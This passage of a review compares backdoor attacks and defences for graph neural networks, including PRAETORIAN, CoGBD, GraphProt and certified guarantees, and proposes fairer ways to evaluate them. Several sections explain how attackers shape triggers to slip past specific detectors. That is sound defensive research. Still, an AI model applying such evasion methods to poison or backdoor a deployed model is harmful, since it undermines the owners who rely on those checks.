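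This question matters less to an owner, who can use the recommended detector but may need to protect a GraphSAGE model or a contrastive encoder. The attacks also used a GCN as their surrogate model, so these results don't show how PRAETORIAN handles a trigger developed on one architecture and used against another.

### Adaptive attacks on PRAETORIAN

PRAETORIAN has been tested against more adaptive attacks than the other defences here. The most successful one used a single trigger node, which leaves no pattern within the trigger, and poisoned only nodes that already belonged to the target class. With ten poisoned nodes in Cora, this version of DPGBA had an ASR of 53.7% without a defence and 18.1% with PRAETORIAN, which found only 28% of the poisoned nodes. Poisoning more nodes made the attack easier to detect, and at 40 nodes the ASR with PRAETORIAN was 0.4%.

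Another attack added heavy random noise to the triggers to hide their pattern. To reach an ASR of 80% on Cora, the attacker had to poison at least 80 nodes or use very large triggers, and clean accuracy fell by at least ten points. This trade-off was much milder on PubMed, although Yang, Tang and colleagues present it as a general dilemma for attackers. Attackers could reach 80% there with 640 poisoned nodes or 50-node triggers, with an average drop in accuracy of as little as two points. An owner might not notice such a small drop, although a check for nodes with unusually many neighbours could expose the largest triggers.

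The strongest attacker had a copy of the detector and trained DPGBA's triggers against it. PRAETORIAN reduced the ASR from 98.1% to zero, but clean accuracy was 68.1%, about 16 points below that of a model trained on the clean graph, so an attacker who only wanted to damage the model would have succeeded.

These tests leave out triggers that change a node's existing features. Yang, Tang and colleagues cite two recent clean-label attacks, one by Xia and colleagues, but say they couldn't reproduce either because they found no public code. They instead built clean-label versions of UGBA and DPGBA, which still attach new nodes.

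### CoGBD and triggers hidden in features

CoGBD is meant to catch both kinds of trigger. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* tested it against SPEAR, an attack that changes about 2% of a node's features and adds no edges. RIGBD therefore had no trigger edge to drop, and SPEAR's ASR was still 62% on Cora and 90% to 100% on the other three datasets. Prune and OD also failed, with ASRs between 73% and 100%.

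CoGBD relies on what it calls feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours:

H(v) = similarity( x_v, combined features of v's neighbours )

On OGB-arxiv, clean nodes averaged about 0.8, while nodes poisoned by SPEAR and DPGBA's trigger nodes each averaged 0.09. The gap was much smaller on Flickr, where nodes poisoned by SPEAR averaged 0.31 and clean nodes 0.32. UGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv scored 0.80, almost the same as clean nodes.

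CoGBD therefore doesn't use H directly. It trains a GCN autoencoder that predicts both a node's features, x̂, and the combined features of its neighbours, m̂. Each node then gets an error:

e = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖m − m̂‖² + β‖x − m̂‖²

Here x and m are the true values, and α and β set the weights. This β is unrelated to RIGBD's drop rate. The last term is large when a node differs from the neighbourhood the autoencoder predicts. Without this term, the ASR on OGB-arxiv rose from 2.9% to 54% for UGBA and from 0.1% to 79% for DPGBA.

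By default, CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes and trains the classifier to be less confident in the labels of suspected poisoned nodes. On Cora, 3% is about 70 nodes, while the 40 poisoned nodes and their three-node triggers total 160. If CoGBD kept its default there, it must have missed more than half of the 160, and the modified training must have dealt with the rest.

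The training also gives each node a weight that depends on its error. The published formula for suspicion is

suspicion = sigmoid( −(e − mean error) / (τ × standard deviation) )

where τ controls how sharply the weight changes. The text states that suspicion should rise with the error, but the minus sign makes it fall. With τ = 1, a node two standard deviations above the mean would get 0.12 when it should get 0.88. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who copies the formula would give the most suspicious nodes the most trust.

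In the reported results, CoGBD held ASR to at most 1.1% in 14 of 16 cases. The exceptions were 7.3% against SPEAR on PubMed and 2.9% against UGBA on OGB-arxiv. Clean accuracy stayed within about two points of an undefended GCN's.

Tuning could make these results hard to repeat. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* varied the weights α and β from 1/16 to 16, and against DPGBA the ASR came close to zero only when β was above 2. An owner doesn't know which attack to expect and can't measure its ASR, so they would need a rule for choosing these weights from the poisoned graph alone. None of the four attacks in the main comparison was designed to evade CoGBD, but an attacker could add a penalty for low homophily, much as UGBA added one for dissimilar neighbours to get past Prune.

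*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* also claims that CoGBD transfers to other GNN architectures, though its main results are all for a two-layer GCN. CoGBD identifies suspected triggers before it trains the classifier, so switching the classifier from GCN to GAT doesn't affect detection and tests only whether the special loss still works. Even a good result would apply only to supervised models. If the owner used a contrastive or frozen encoder, the loss couldn't change it. Only deleting suspected trigger edges would protect the encoder, and that doesn't work against SPEAR, which adds no edges.

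## Can a deployed model be protected by a defence that cannot see inside it?

RIGBD, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD all need the training data and the right to train a new model. A user who receives a finished model usually has neither. If the model runs as a prediction service, the user also can't read its parameters and can only send it graphs and receive labels.

Some protection is possible because the user controls what goes into the model. The best-documented method, GraphProt, runs the model on several small pieces of each graph and takes a majority vote. It works well against attacks that don't anticipate it, but its formal guarantee covers only very small triggers.

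### What each level of access allows

| The defender has... | Possible defences |
|---|---|
| Predictions only | Filter each input, or vote over altered copies of it |
| Gradients or parameters too | Find the part of an input that drives the prediction, and remove it |
| Permission to change the model, and usually some clean data | Prune, fine-tune or unlearn |
| The training data | Clean the data and train a new model |

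A defender with access to a model's gradients or parameters can use an explanation tool, which estimates how much each node or edge contributes to a prediction. Gradients give a score for every edge at once, and a trigger should stand out because it causes the model to predict the target class. A defender who sees only predictions could in principle find the trigger by deleting every possible group of nodes in turn, but a 50-node graph contains about 2.1 million groups of five.

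Jiang and Li took the explanation approach in 2022. According to *GraphProt* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), Jiang and Li's defence uses poisoned data to set its thresholds for recognising a trigger, and someone who has just downloaded a model is unlikely to have any. In 2024, Downer, Wang and Wang introduced GNNSecurer, which combines explanation scores with measures of a graph's structure.

A defender who can change the parameters can try to remove the backdoor. In unlearning, the defender trains the model further, for instance on triggered graphs with their true labels, so that it stops responding to the trigger. *No Matter What You Do* (2024) applies unlearning to GNNs. This is difficult because the defender doesn't know the trigger, but Yang, Li and Li suggest that defenders could reverse-engineer possible triggers, as they already do for image models. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025)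 addresses the case where users have a model from an untrusted third party and only a little clean data.

The label "black-box" is as unreliable for defences as it is for attacks. *Black-Box Graph Backdoor Defense* (2023) presents BloGBaD, which needs neither the model's parameters nor its training data. It looks for suspicious nodes in the test graphs and cleans their features. It then fine-tunes the model, which the user of a prediction service can't do without the provider's help.

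### How GraphProt works

GraphProt protects graph classifiers and needs only the input graph and a few queries. An earlier version appeared as *Defense-as-a-Service* (2024). It has three steps:

1. Divide the graph's nodes into two groups by their connections, then again by their features. Delete the nodes that fall into the smaller group both times.
2. Take K small samples of the remaining nodes, with the edges between them.
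3. Run the model on each sample and return the label with the most votes.

There is always a smaller group, so the first step can delete genuine nodes from a clean graph. In a molecule, a few atoms of a rare element might look as unusual as a trigger. The filter can also miss a trigger that looks ordinary. *DMGNN* (2024) describes triggers whose features already occur in clean samples as extremely stealthy. The defence therefore depends heavily on the vote.

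GraphProt has three versions, which differ in how they sample the graph. GraphProt-R picks nodes at random. GraphProt-T divides the graph into clusters and takes one node from each, which should make it less likely to pick several neighbouring trigger nodes. GraphProt-TF does the same and also sets a random 20% of the features to zero. By default, GraphProt takes five samples, each with about 20% of the nodes. In the AIDS dataset, where molecules have 15.7 nodes on average, each sample has about three nodes.

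The published description of GraphProt-T sets the number of clusters to the number of nodes divided by K, the number of samples, so each sample gets smaller as K grows. Yang, Lai and colleagues tested up to 22 samples on the AIDS dataset, where this rule would leave every sample of an average molecule empty. They presumably fixed the sample size separately for that test.

### Can part of a trigger still work?

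Voting relies on the assumption that a broken trigger is harmless. Suppose the defender makes many copies of a graph, keeping each node with probability 0.3, and the trigger has three nodes. All three survive in only 0.3³ = 2.7% of copies:

| Trigger nodes left | Share of copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3% |
| 1 | 44.1% |
| 2 | 18.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% |

If only the whole trigger works, the attacker has almost no chance of winning the vote. But 65.7% of copies contain at least one trigger node, so if a single node is enough, the attacker will usually win.

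UGBA's one-node triggers often are enough on OGB-arxiv, and Dai and colleagues found that most of them still work against a defended model:

| Trigger nodes | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 93.8% | 89.0% |

If each fragment of a three-node trigger worked as well as an undefended UGBA trigger of the same size, the target class would get an average of

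0.441 × 83.0% + 0.189 × 98.9% + 0.027 × 98.8% = 58% of the votes

This estimate is pessimistic because a node left over from a larger trigger may be much less effective than one of UGBA's one-node triggers. UGBA trained those triggers to work alone, and the target model learned from poisoned nodes that carried them.

UGBA also connects its trigger to the target node by a single edge. If the trigger node on that edge is removed, the other trigger nodes are no longer connected to the target. The connecting node survives in only 30% of copies, so the trigger could win at most about 30% of the votes. An attacker who expected a vote could get around this by connecting all three trigger nodes directly to the target and training each one to work alone.

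Voting over more copies increases the chance that the class favoured in most copies wins. With two classes, if the target class wins 30% of copies, it has a 16% chance of winning a vote over five copies and almost no chance over 1,000. If it wins 58%, it has a 65% chance over five copies and is almost certain to win over 1,000.

### Results on three architectures

Yang, Lai and colleagues tested GraphProt on six graph classification datasets. Their attacker uses GTA with five-node triggers and can control the training process, which makes it stronger than a black-box attacker. The table shows ASRs averaged over the datasets, with the average loss of clean accuracy (in percentage points) in brackets. Fine-pruning removes some of the model's parameters and then fine-tunes it. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the graph and combines the predictions.

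| Defence | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% (1.5) | 93.5% (1.4) | 94.0% (1.2) |
| Randomised smoothing | 37.8% (1.1) | 43.3% (0.2) | 38.4% (1.5) |
| Fine-pruning | 28.5% (10.8) | 30.1% (9.5) | 31.8% (9.7) |
| GNNSecurer | 22.7% (6.5) | 23.5% (5.2) | 17.6% (6.0) |
| GraphProt-R | 20.7% (3.9) | 23.5% (4.0) | 20.1% (3.4) |
| GraphProt-T | 15.0% (3.2) | 16.5% (3.2) | 16.9% (4.0) |
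| GraphProt-TF | 14.1% (6.0) | 18.6% (7.5) | 18.0% (5.7) |
| None, but trained on clean data | 15.6% (0) | 16.6% (0) | 16.3% (0) |

The last row is the clean-target control that most attack studies leave out. GraphProt-T lowers the ASR to about that control's level on all three architectures, so little sign of the learned backdoor remains. Yang, Lai and colleagues attribute the attack's success on clean models to GTA's triggers acting as adversarial examples, though ordinary classification errors could also contribute.

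GraphProt also did better than fine-pruning, which needs far more access to the model. But fine-pruning dates from 2018, before graph backdoors, so this result doesn't mean that access to the parameters is useless.

This also tests the defence fairly well on unseen models. The chosen sampling rate and share of features to keep worked best in tests with a GCN on the AIDS dataset, and they worked about as well on GraphSAGE and GAT. The defence has no detector to train, so it has less that could overfit to one architecture.

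GraphProt-T was nearly as effective against two other attacks on GCN. It cut SBA's average ASR from 72.5% to 11.9%, compared with 6.1% on clean models. It cut the ASR of Motif, whose triggers are based on small recurring graph patterns, from 89.8% to 15.0%, compared with 8.2% on clean models.

These results support the assumption that trigger fragments are mostly harmless, at least for these attacks. A five-node trigger can't fit into a three-node sample, but about 70% of random samples from an average AIDS molecule would contain at least one trigger node if the filter deleted nothing. If single nodes were enough to activate the backdoor, GraphProt-R should have done much worse.

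However, none of the three attacks was designed to work in fragments. Large triggers are also a problem. On the AIDS dataset, the attack success rate rose sharply once the trigger reached about eight nodes, or half the size of the average molecule.

### What the guarantee covers

GraphProt-R comes with a certificate, a proof that no trigger up to a certain size can change the vote for a given graph. The proof holds whatever the trigger looks like, so it covers attackers who know about the defence.

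Suppose a graph has n nodes and the attacker alters r of them. Each sample consists of s random draws, and the same node can come up more than once. The probability that a sample misses every altered node is

q = ((n − r) / n)^s

The model gives these samples the same labels as before. In the worst case, every other sample switches from the leading class A to the runner-up B. A's share of the votes then falls by at most 1 − q, and B's rises by at most 1 − q. A is therefore certain to stay ahead if

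p_A − p_B > 2(1 − q)

where p_A and p_B are the two classes' shares before the attack. For a 50-node graph and samples of ten draws, this gives:

| Altered nodes | Samples that miss them all | Lead that A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7% | 36.6 points |
| 2 | 66.5% | 67.0 points |
| 3 | 53.9% | 92.3 points |
| 4 | 43.4% | Impossible |
| 5 | 34.9% | Impossible |

A lead can't exceed 100 points, so the guarantee here covers triggers of at most three nodes. A larger graph hardly raises this limit, because at a 20% sampling rate the samples grow with the graph. The main tests used five-node triggers, so their good results come with no guarantee.

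Yang, Lai and colleagues print a weaker condition for this case. Apart from small rounding terms, it is 2q > 1 − (p_A − p_B), with a 1 where the derivation above has a 2. With q = 0.5 and a lead of 50 points, their version would certify the graph even though half the samples could switch class. The 1 is probably a misprint, because their separate condition for inserted nodes gives the stricter version when the graph's size stays the same.

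The defender also has to estimate p_A and p_B from the votes. If all five votes agree, the defender can be 95% confident only that p_A is at least 55%. With two classes, this guarantees a lead of 10 points, which is too small to certify the 50-node graph against a single altered node. Yang, Lai and colleagues tested the certificate with 1,000 votes per graph, and that many could be expensive if the provider charges for each query.

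Even then, the guarantee applied to only a minority of graphs. Certified accuracy is the share of clean test graphs that meet the condition and that the vote classifies correctly. It peaked at 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on NCI1, another molecule dataset. By the calculation above, these figures should apply to triggers of about three nodes or fewer.

The condition also seems to leave out the filter. A trigger could change which genuine nodes the filter deletes, and so alter even samples with no trigger nodes. A user who wants the guarantee should probably skip the filter.

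Certified defences against graph backdoors predate GraphProt: Zhang and colleagues tested one based on randomised smoothing when they introduced SBA. In the GraphProt comparison, smoothing left SBA with an average ASR of 26.1% against GCN, more than twice the rate under GraphProt-T. However, smoothing reduced clean accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 3.5 for GraphProt-T.

Newer work tries to strengthen the guarantees. Kato, Meguro and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Noise Based Robustness Certification Against Backdoor Attacks in Graph Neural Networks*, argue that existing methods produce weaker certificates because they add uniform noise to the entire dataset. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents PGNNCert, which covers changes to edges, nodes and features and gives a certain guarantee rather than a highly probable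 one. But PGNNCert defends against poisoning during training, so whoever trains the model would have to apply it.

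## How should black-box attacks and defences be tested?

GraphProt's settings worked best in tests on a GCN, and then worked about as well on GraphSAGE and GAT. For many other methods, it's hard to find out which models the researchers used to choose the settings. This matters because "black-box" and "unseen" are claims about what someone didn't know. To justify either word, researchers have to score a method on models they didn't use to build or tune it.

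### Which models to hold out

Suppose a group develops a defence on supervised GCN and GraphSAGE models. The group can train these development models as often as it likes and adjust the defence whenever a trigger gets through. It doesn't touch GAT, GIN or any contrastive model until the defence is finished. Each score then belongs in one of four cells:

| | Supervised learning | Contrastive learning |
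|---|---|---|
| GCN, GraphSAGE | Development models | New paradigm |
| GAT, GIN | New architecture | New architecture and new paradigm |

If the defence works on a supervised GAT but fails on a contrastive GCN, the training paradigm is the likely cause. Testing only contrastive GATs wouldn't identify the cause. Attacks can be tested the same way, with the surrogates as development models and the targets held out. It's better to hold out whole architectures than wider versions of the same one.

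CP-GBA is an example of how the cells can overlap. Liu and Li tested it on eleven types of model from three paradigms, but built the triggers using one from each (GCN, GRACE and GraphPrompt). Excluding those three leaves eight models but no new paradigm. The contrastive and prompt-learning targets all had two-layer GCN encoders too, so the bottom-right cell would be empty.

Liu and Li could fix some of this with triggers they already have, because they trained versions of CP-GBA on seven surrogates. A table of the ASR for every pair of surrogate and target would show, for instance, how well triggers from a supervised GCN work against contrastive models.

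A full test would go like this:

1. List the development models and the held-out models before running anything.
2. Tune on the development models only. This includes the trigger size, penalty weights, thresholds and the rule for when to stop training.
3. Freeze the code and every setting.
4. Train each held-out model several times and score it, with a clean-target control.
5. Publish the ASR and clean accuracy for each model separately.

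If the researchers change a setting after seeing the scores, the held-out models have become development models, and the next test needs new ones.

### Whose validation performance?

Researchers normally choose settings on a validation set, a group of nodes they keep apart from training and testing. This stops information about the test nodes from influencing the settings, but it doesn't ensure that the test models are unseen. If a researcher picks the trigger size that works best on a GAT's validation nodes and then reports the ASR on the same GAT's test nodes, the GAT is not an unseen model, even though the test nodes are new.

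The leak can be large even if no setting is better than another. Suppose an attack has ten settings, each with a true ASR of 70% against a GAT, and each measurement varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher who tries each setting once on the GAT and reports the best result should expect about 78%.

Dai and colleagues don't say whose model they used to tune UGBA, but it was probably a defended one. They chose the weight β and threshold T of its similarity penalty by grid search. The penalty is meant to get triggers past defences and has no obvious benefit against an undefended model, so a search scored on undefended models would have been unlikely to keep it. If they did tune the attack on a defended model, they knew about the defence, though they don't say that the attacker in their threat model does.

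Liu and Li don't say which of their eleven types of model supplied the validation scores, or whether all of them did.

The clearest account of tuning is in the PRAETORIAN tests. Yang, Tang and colleagues rule out any use of test labels, test-time triggers or attack-specific test statistics, for both their own defence and the older ones. They searched over the settings that control each older defence's strength and reported the best result on the validation set. They describe this as favourable to the older defences, but it may have put them at a disadvantage if "best" meant the highest accuracy on clean validation nodes. The search would then tend to select weak settings, because a weak defence usually does less damage to accuracy. This might partly explain why RIGBD did so badly in their tests, though they don't give enough detail to be sure.

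Public code can sometimes settle such questions. Dai and colleagues link to a repository, as do Liu and Li, but the final settings alone wouldn't be enough. A reader needs the script that ran the search, and ideally its log, to see which model produced each score.

### One threshold or three?

Here is an invented example. A defence trains a model on the poisoned graph, gives every node a suspicion score, and deletes the nodes that score above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more triggers but also more genuine nodes. The researchers want the lowest ASR they can get while losing no more than two points of clean accuracy. The table shows the ASR, with the loss of accuracy in brackets:

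| Threshold | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% (4.0) | 3% (1.0) | 1% (6.0) |
| 0.5 | 4% (1.0) | 45% (0.5) | 3% (3.0) |
| 0.7 | 30% (0.5) | 80% (0.0) | 8% (1.0) |

On the GCN, the best permitted threshold is 0.5. If the researchers freeze it and move on to the other models, the defence lets 45% of attacks through on the GAT. On GraphSAGE it stops nearly all of them but breaks the limit on accuracy. If they choose a new threshold for each architecture, they get 0.3 for GAT and 0.7 for GraphSAGE, and the results look much better:

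| Procedure | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | Mean ASR | Worst ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from the GCN | 4% | 45% | 3% | 17% | 45% |
| New threshold for each | 4% | 3% | 8% | 5% | 8% |

Both procedures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The frozen threshold shows how the defence performs when an owner downloads it and applies it to a model its designers never tried, so only this procedure supports a claim about unseen models. The separate thresholds show how well the defence could do if somebody tuned it for each model. To tune it, the owner would need examples of the attacker's triggers to measure the ASR.

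Researchers can also freeze the rule that sets a cutoff instead of the cutoff itself. Prune deletes roughly the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity, so the cutoff adjusts to each graph and the owner doesn't need to know anything about the attack. In the example, "delete the 5% of nodes with the highest scores" might work on all three architectures even though their scores are on different scales. The test is still fair as long as the researchers choose the 5% before they look at the held-out models.

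Researchers should report the worst result across architectures as well as the mean, because an owner usually deploys one model. The owner of the GAT faces an ASR of 45%, even though the average over three architectures is 17%. For an attack, the worst result is the lowest ASR, since the attacker can't choose the target's architecture. Researchers should average several runs for each architecture before picking the worst, or they will often just pick the unluckiest run.

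### Why rates from different papers don't line up

On OGB-arxiv without a defence, UGBA's ASR is 96.6% in the tests by Dai and colleagues, 99.0% in those by Yang, Tang and colleagues, and 70% in those by Liu and Li. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 96.6% is an average over three supervised architectures, the 99.0% is for a GCN alone, and the 70% covers all three training paradigms.

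The attack budgets differ too. Dai and colleagues poisoned 160 nodes, while Yang, Tang and colleagues poisoned 565. Dai and colleagues varied UGBA's budget in a separate experiment, but only up to 480.

The number of honest labels also affects how much a false one counts. Dai and colleagues labelled 10% of the nodes, and Liu and Li labelled 20%. If both figures are shares of the training graph, which has about 135,000 nodes, these are the shares of all labels that would be false under each budget:

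| Poisoned nodes | 10% of nodes labelled | 20% of nodes labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 565 | 4.0% | 2.0% |

The highest share is almost seven times the lowest, so "UGBA on OGB-arxiv" can mean quite different attacks.

Even tests of the same defence can differ. Yang, Tang and colleagues apply Prune and OD only during training, although both can also filter the graph at test time, and OD's inventors used it that way. This may partly explain why UGBA kept an ASR of 57% on Cora under OD in the PRAETORIAN tests, when the original figure was zero. Yang, Tang and colleagues also exclude triggered nodes that already belong to the target class from the ASR, which Dai and colleagues may not have done.

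The only reliable way to compare two methods is to run them on the same split, with the same labels, budget, target models and definition of ASR. If that's impractical, a curve of ASR against budget is more useful than a single point, because another group can then compare results at a budget both have tested.

### A review of 183 defence papers

Research on image backdoors has had similar problems for longer. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025, mostly at nine leading conferences, and ran more than 3,000 experiments, all on images.

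Among the papers reviewed, most test a defence on only one to three types of model, usually from the ResNet family. About 58% consider an adaptive attacker. Only 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences report clean accuracy, although a defence can easily reach a low attack success rate (ASR) by ruining the model. About 80% of the papers come with code.

The experiments tested 16 defences (15 in some parts of the paper) against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The attacker poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the data, and some runs had no attack. Three of the four architectures, ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The fourth, ViT-B/16, is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how much each patch should influence the others. The 2,798 successful runs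 took more than 170 days of computing time.

How well a defence worked often depended heavily on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, the Trap and Replace defence cut the average ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. The dataset mattered at least as much. MetaSift, which screens the data before training, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, with an ASR of at most 1% and a clean accuracy of 66% to 80% on every architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many classes, its accuracy was 12.6% even without an attack.

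Abad and colleagues ran each defence with the default settings from its official code. This is the frozen-threshold procedure from the example above, and it measures what a user would get without any tuning. They consider it the only fair and realistic choice, but admit that it probably made several defences perform worse than they could have. Their guidelines allow tuning as long as every defence in a comparison gets the same tuning effort.

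To measure how well the default settings work across datasets, they calculate how far a defence's ASR on each dataset is from its mean over all the datasets, then average these distances. With ASRs of 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 30%, the distances are 20, 10 and 30 points, and the score is 20. A low score means only that the ASR is consistent, so a defence that left it at 90% on every dataset would score zero. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had scores close to zero, but the first two reduced accuracy on ImageNet to almost nothing, and PDB failed to run on that dataset.

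They also repeated one experiment ten times, on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them.

### What carries over to graphs?

Default settings are very likely a problem here too. Prune's 10% rule gives a similarity cutoff of about 0.1 on Cora and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. Using the Cora cutoff on OGB-arxiv would delete far fewer edges than intended, and using the OGB-arxiv cutoff on Cora would delete far more. Results also swing between runs here, as they did for UGBA and DPGBA under Prune and OD.

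Defences should also be tested against simple attacks. Abad and colleagues warn that a defence which stops sophisticated attacks may still fail against simple ones. One of their defences, which groups compatible training data, left an average ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100 against BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest attacks. The PRAETORIAN tests show a similar pattern for graphs. On Flickr, OD cut the ASR of GTA and UGBA to zero but left SBA, which uses random triggers, at 88%. Prune stopped GTA on the same dataset but left SBA at 89%.

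The results on architecture need to be tested separately on graphs. Trap and Replace worked less well on a transformer than on convolutional networks, but GCN, GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE may be more alike than those two, because they all pass messages between neighbours. However, deleting a node changes the input of every neighbour, and each architecture responds to that differently, whereas deleting a suspicious image doesn't alter the other images. Abad and colleagues also didn't vary the training paradigm, so their experiments don't show whether a defence tuned on supervised models protects contrastive ones.

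Their ranking of defences shouldn't carry over at all, because it didn't even hold between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Should a black-box attacker know the defence?

Abad and colleagues recommend always testing a defence against an adaptive attacker. This applies even in the black-box setting, where the attacker can't see the model, because most defences are public and an attacker with the training data can run them. For Prune, the attacker can work out from the graph alone which edges the 10% rule would delete. For PRAETORIAN, the attacker can train a detector on the poisoned graph and check whether it flags the triggers, again without querying the target.

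There are reasonable objections to tests that assume the attacker knows the defence. An attacker who knows nothing about the model may not know which defence the owner chose, or whether there is one. A wrong guess can make the attack fail, as UGBA and DPGBA often did against defences they weren't designed for. Such tests therefore overstate the average danger, and they can't show that an attack works without knowledge of the defence.

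A failed adaptive attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In one PRAETORIAN test, the attacker knew the detector's architecture and trained DPGBA's triggers to fool a similar network. The ASR was only 3% under PRAETORIAN, but it was 72% without any defence, compared with 94% for ordinary DPGBA on Cora. Training the triggers to evade detection seems to have weakened them, which made the test easier for PRAETORIAN to pass.

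On balance, researchers should let the attacker know the defence, but they should state exactly how much and report the results separately:

| The attacker knows... | What the attacker can do | Fits the black-box setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | Build triggers on an undefended surrogate | Yes |
| The method and its default settings | Run a copy of the defence on a surrogate | Yes |
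| The owner's exact settings | Run a more accurate copy | Only if the settings leak |
| The owner's trained detector | Train triggers directly against it | Doubtful, as it needs access to the owner's system |

The second row should be the main test, because it assumes only knowledge that a competent attacker could obtain. By this standard, the strongest attack on PRAETORIAN is more realistic than its "white-box" label suggests. Yang, Tang and colleagues use that label because the attacker fully replicates the detector, but someone with the training graph and the published method could probably build that replica.

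Other rules should stay the same for every row. The adaptive attacker gets the same budget as the ordinary one and tunes only on development models. Researchers should score the attack on held-out models and also report its ASR without a defence, so that readers can judge whether it was a serious attempt. Repeating the adaptive attacks on PRAETORIAN with a GAT or a contrastive encoder in place of the protected GCN would test a well-informed attacker against an unfamiliar target.
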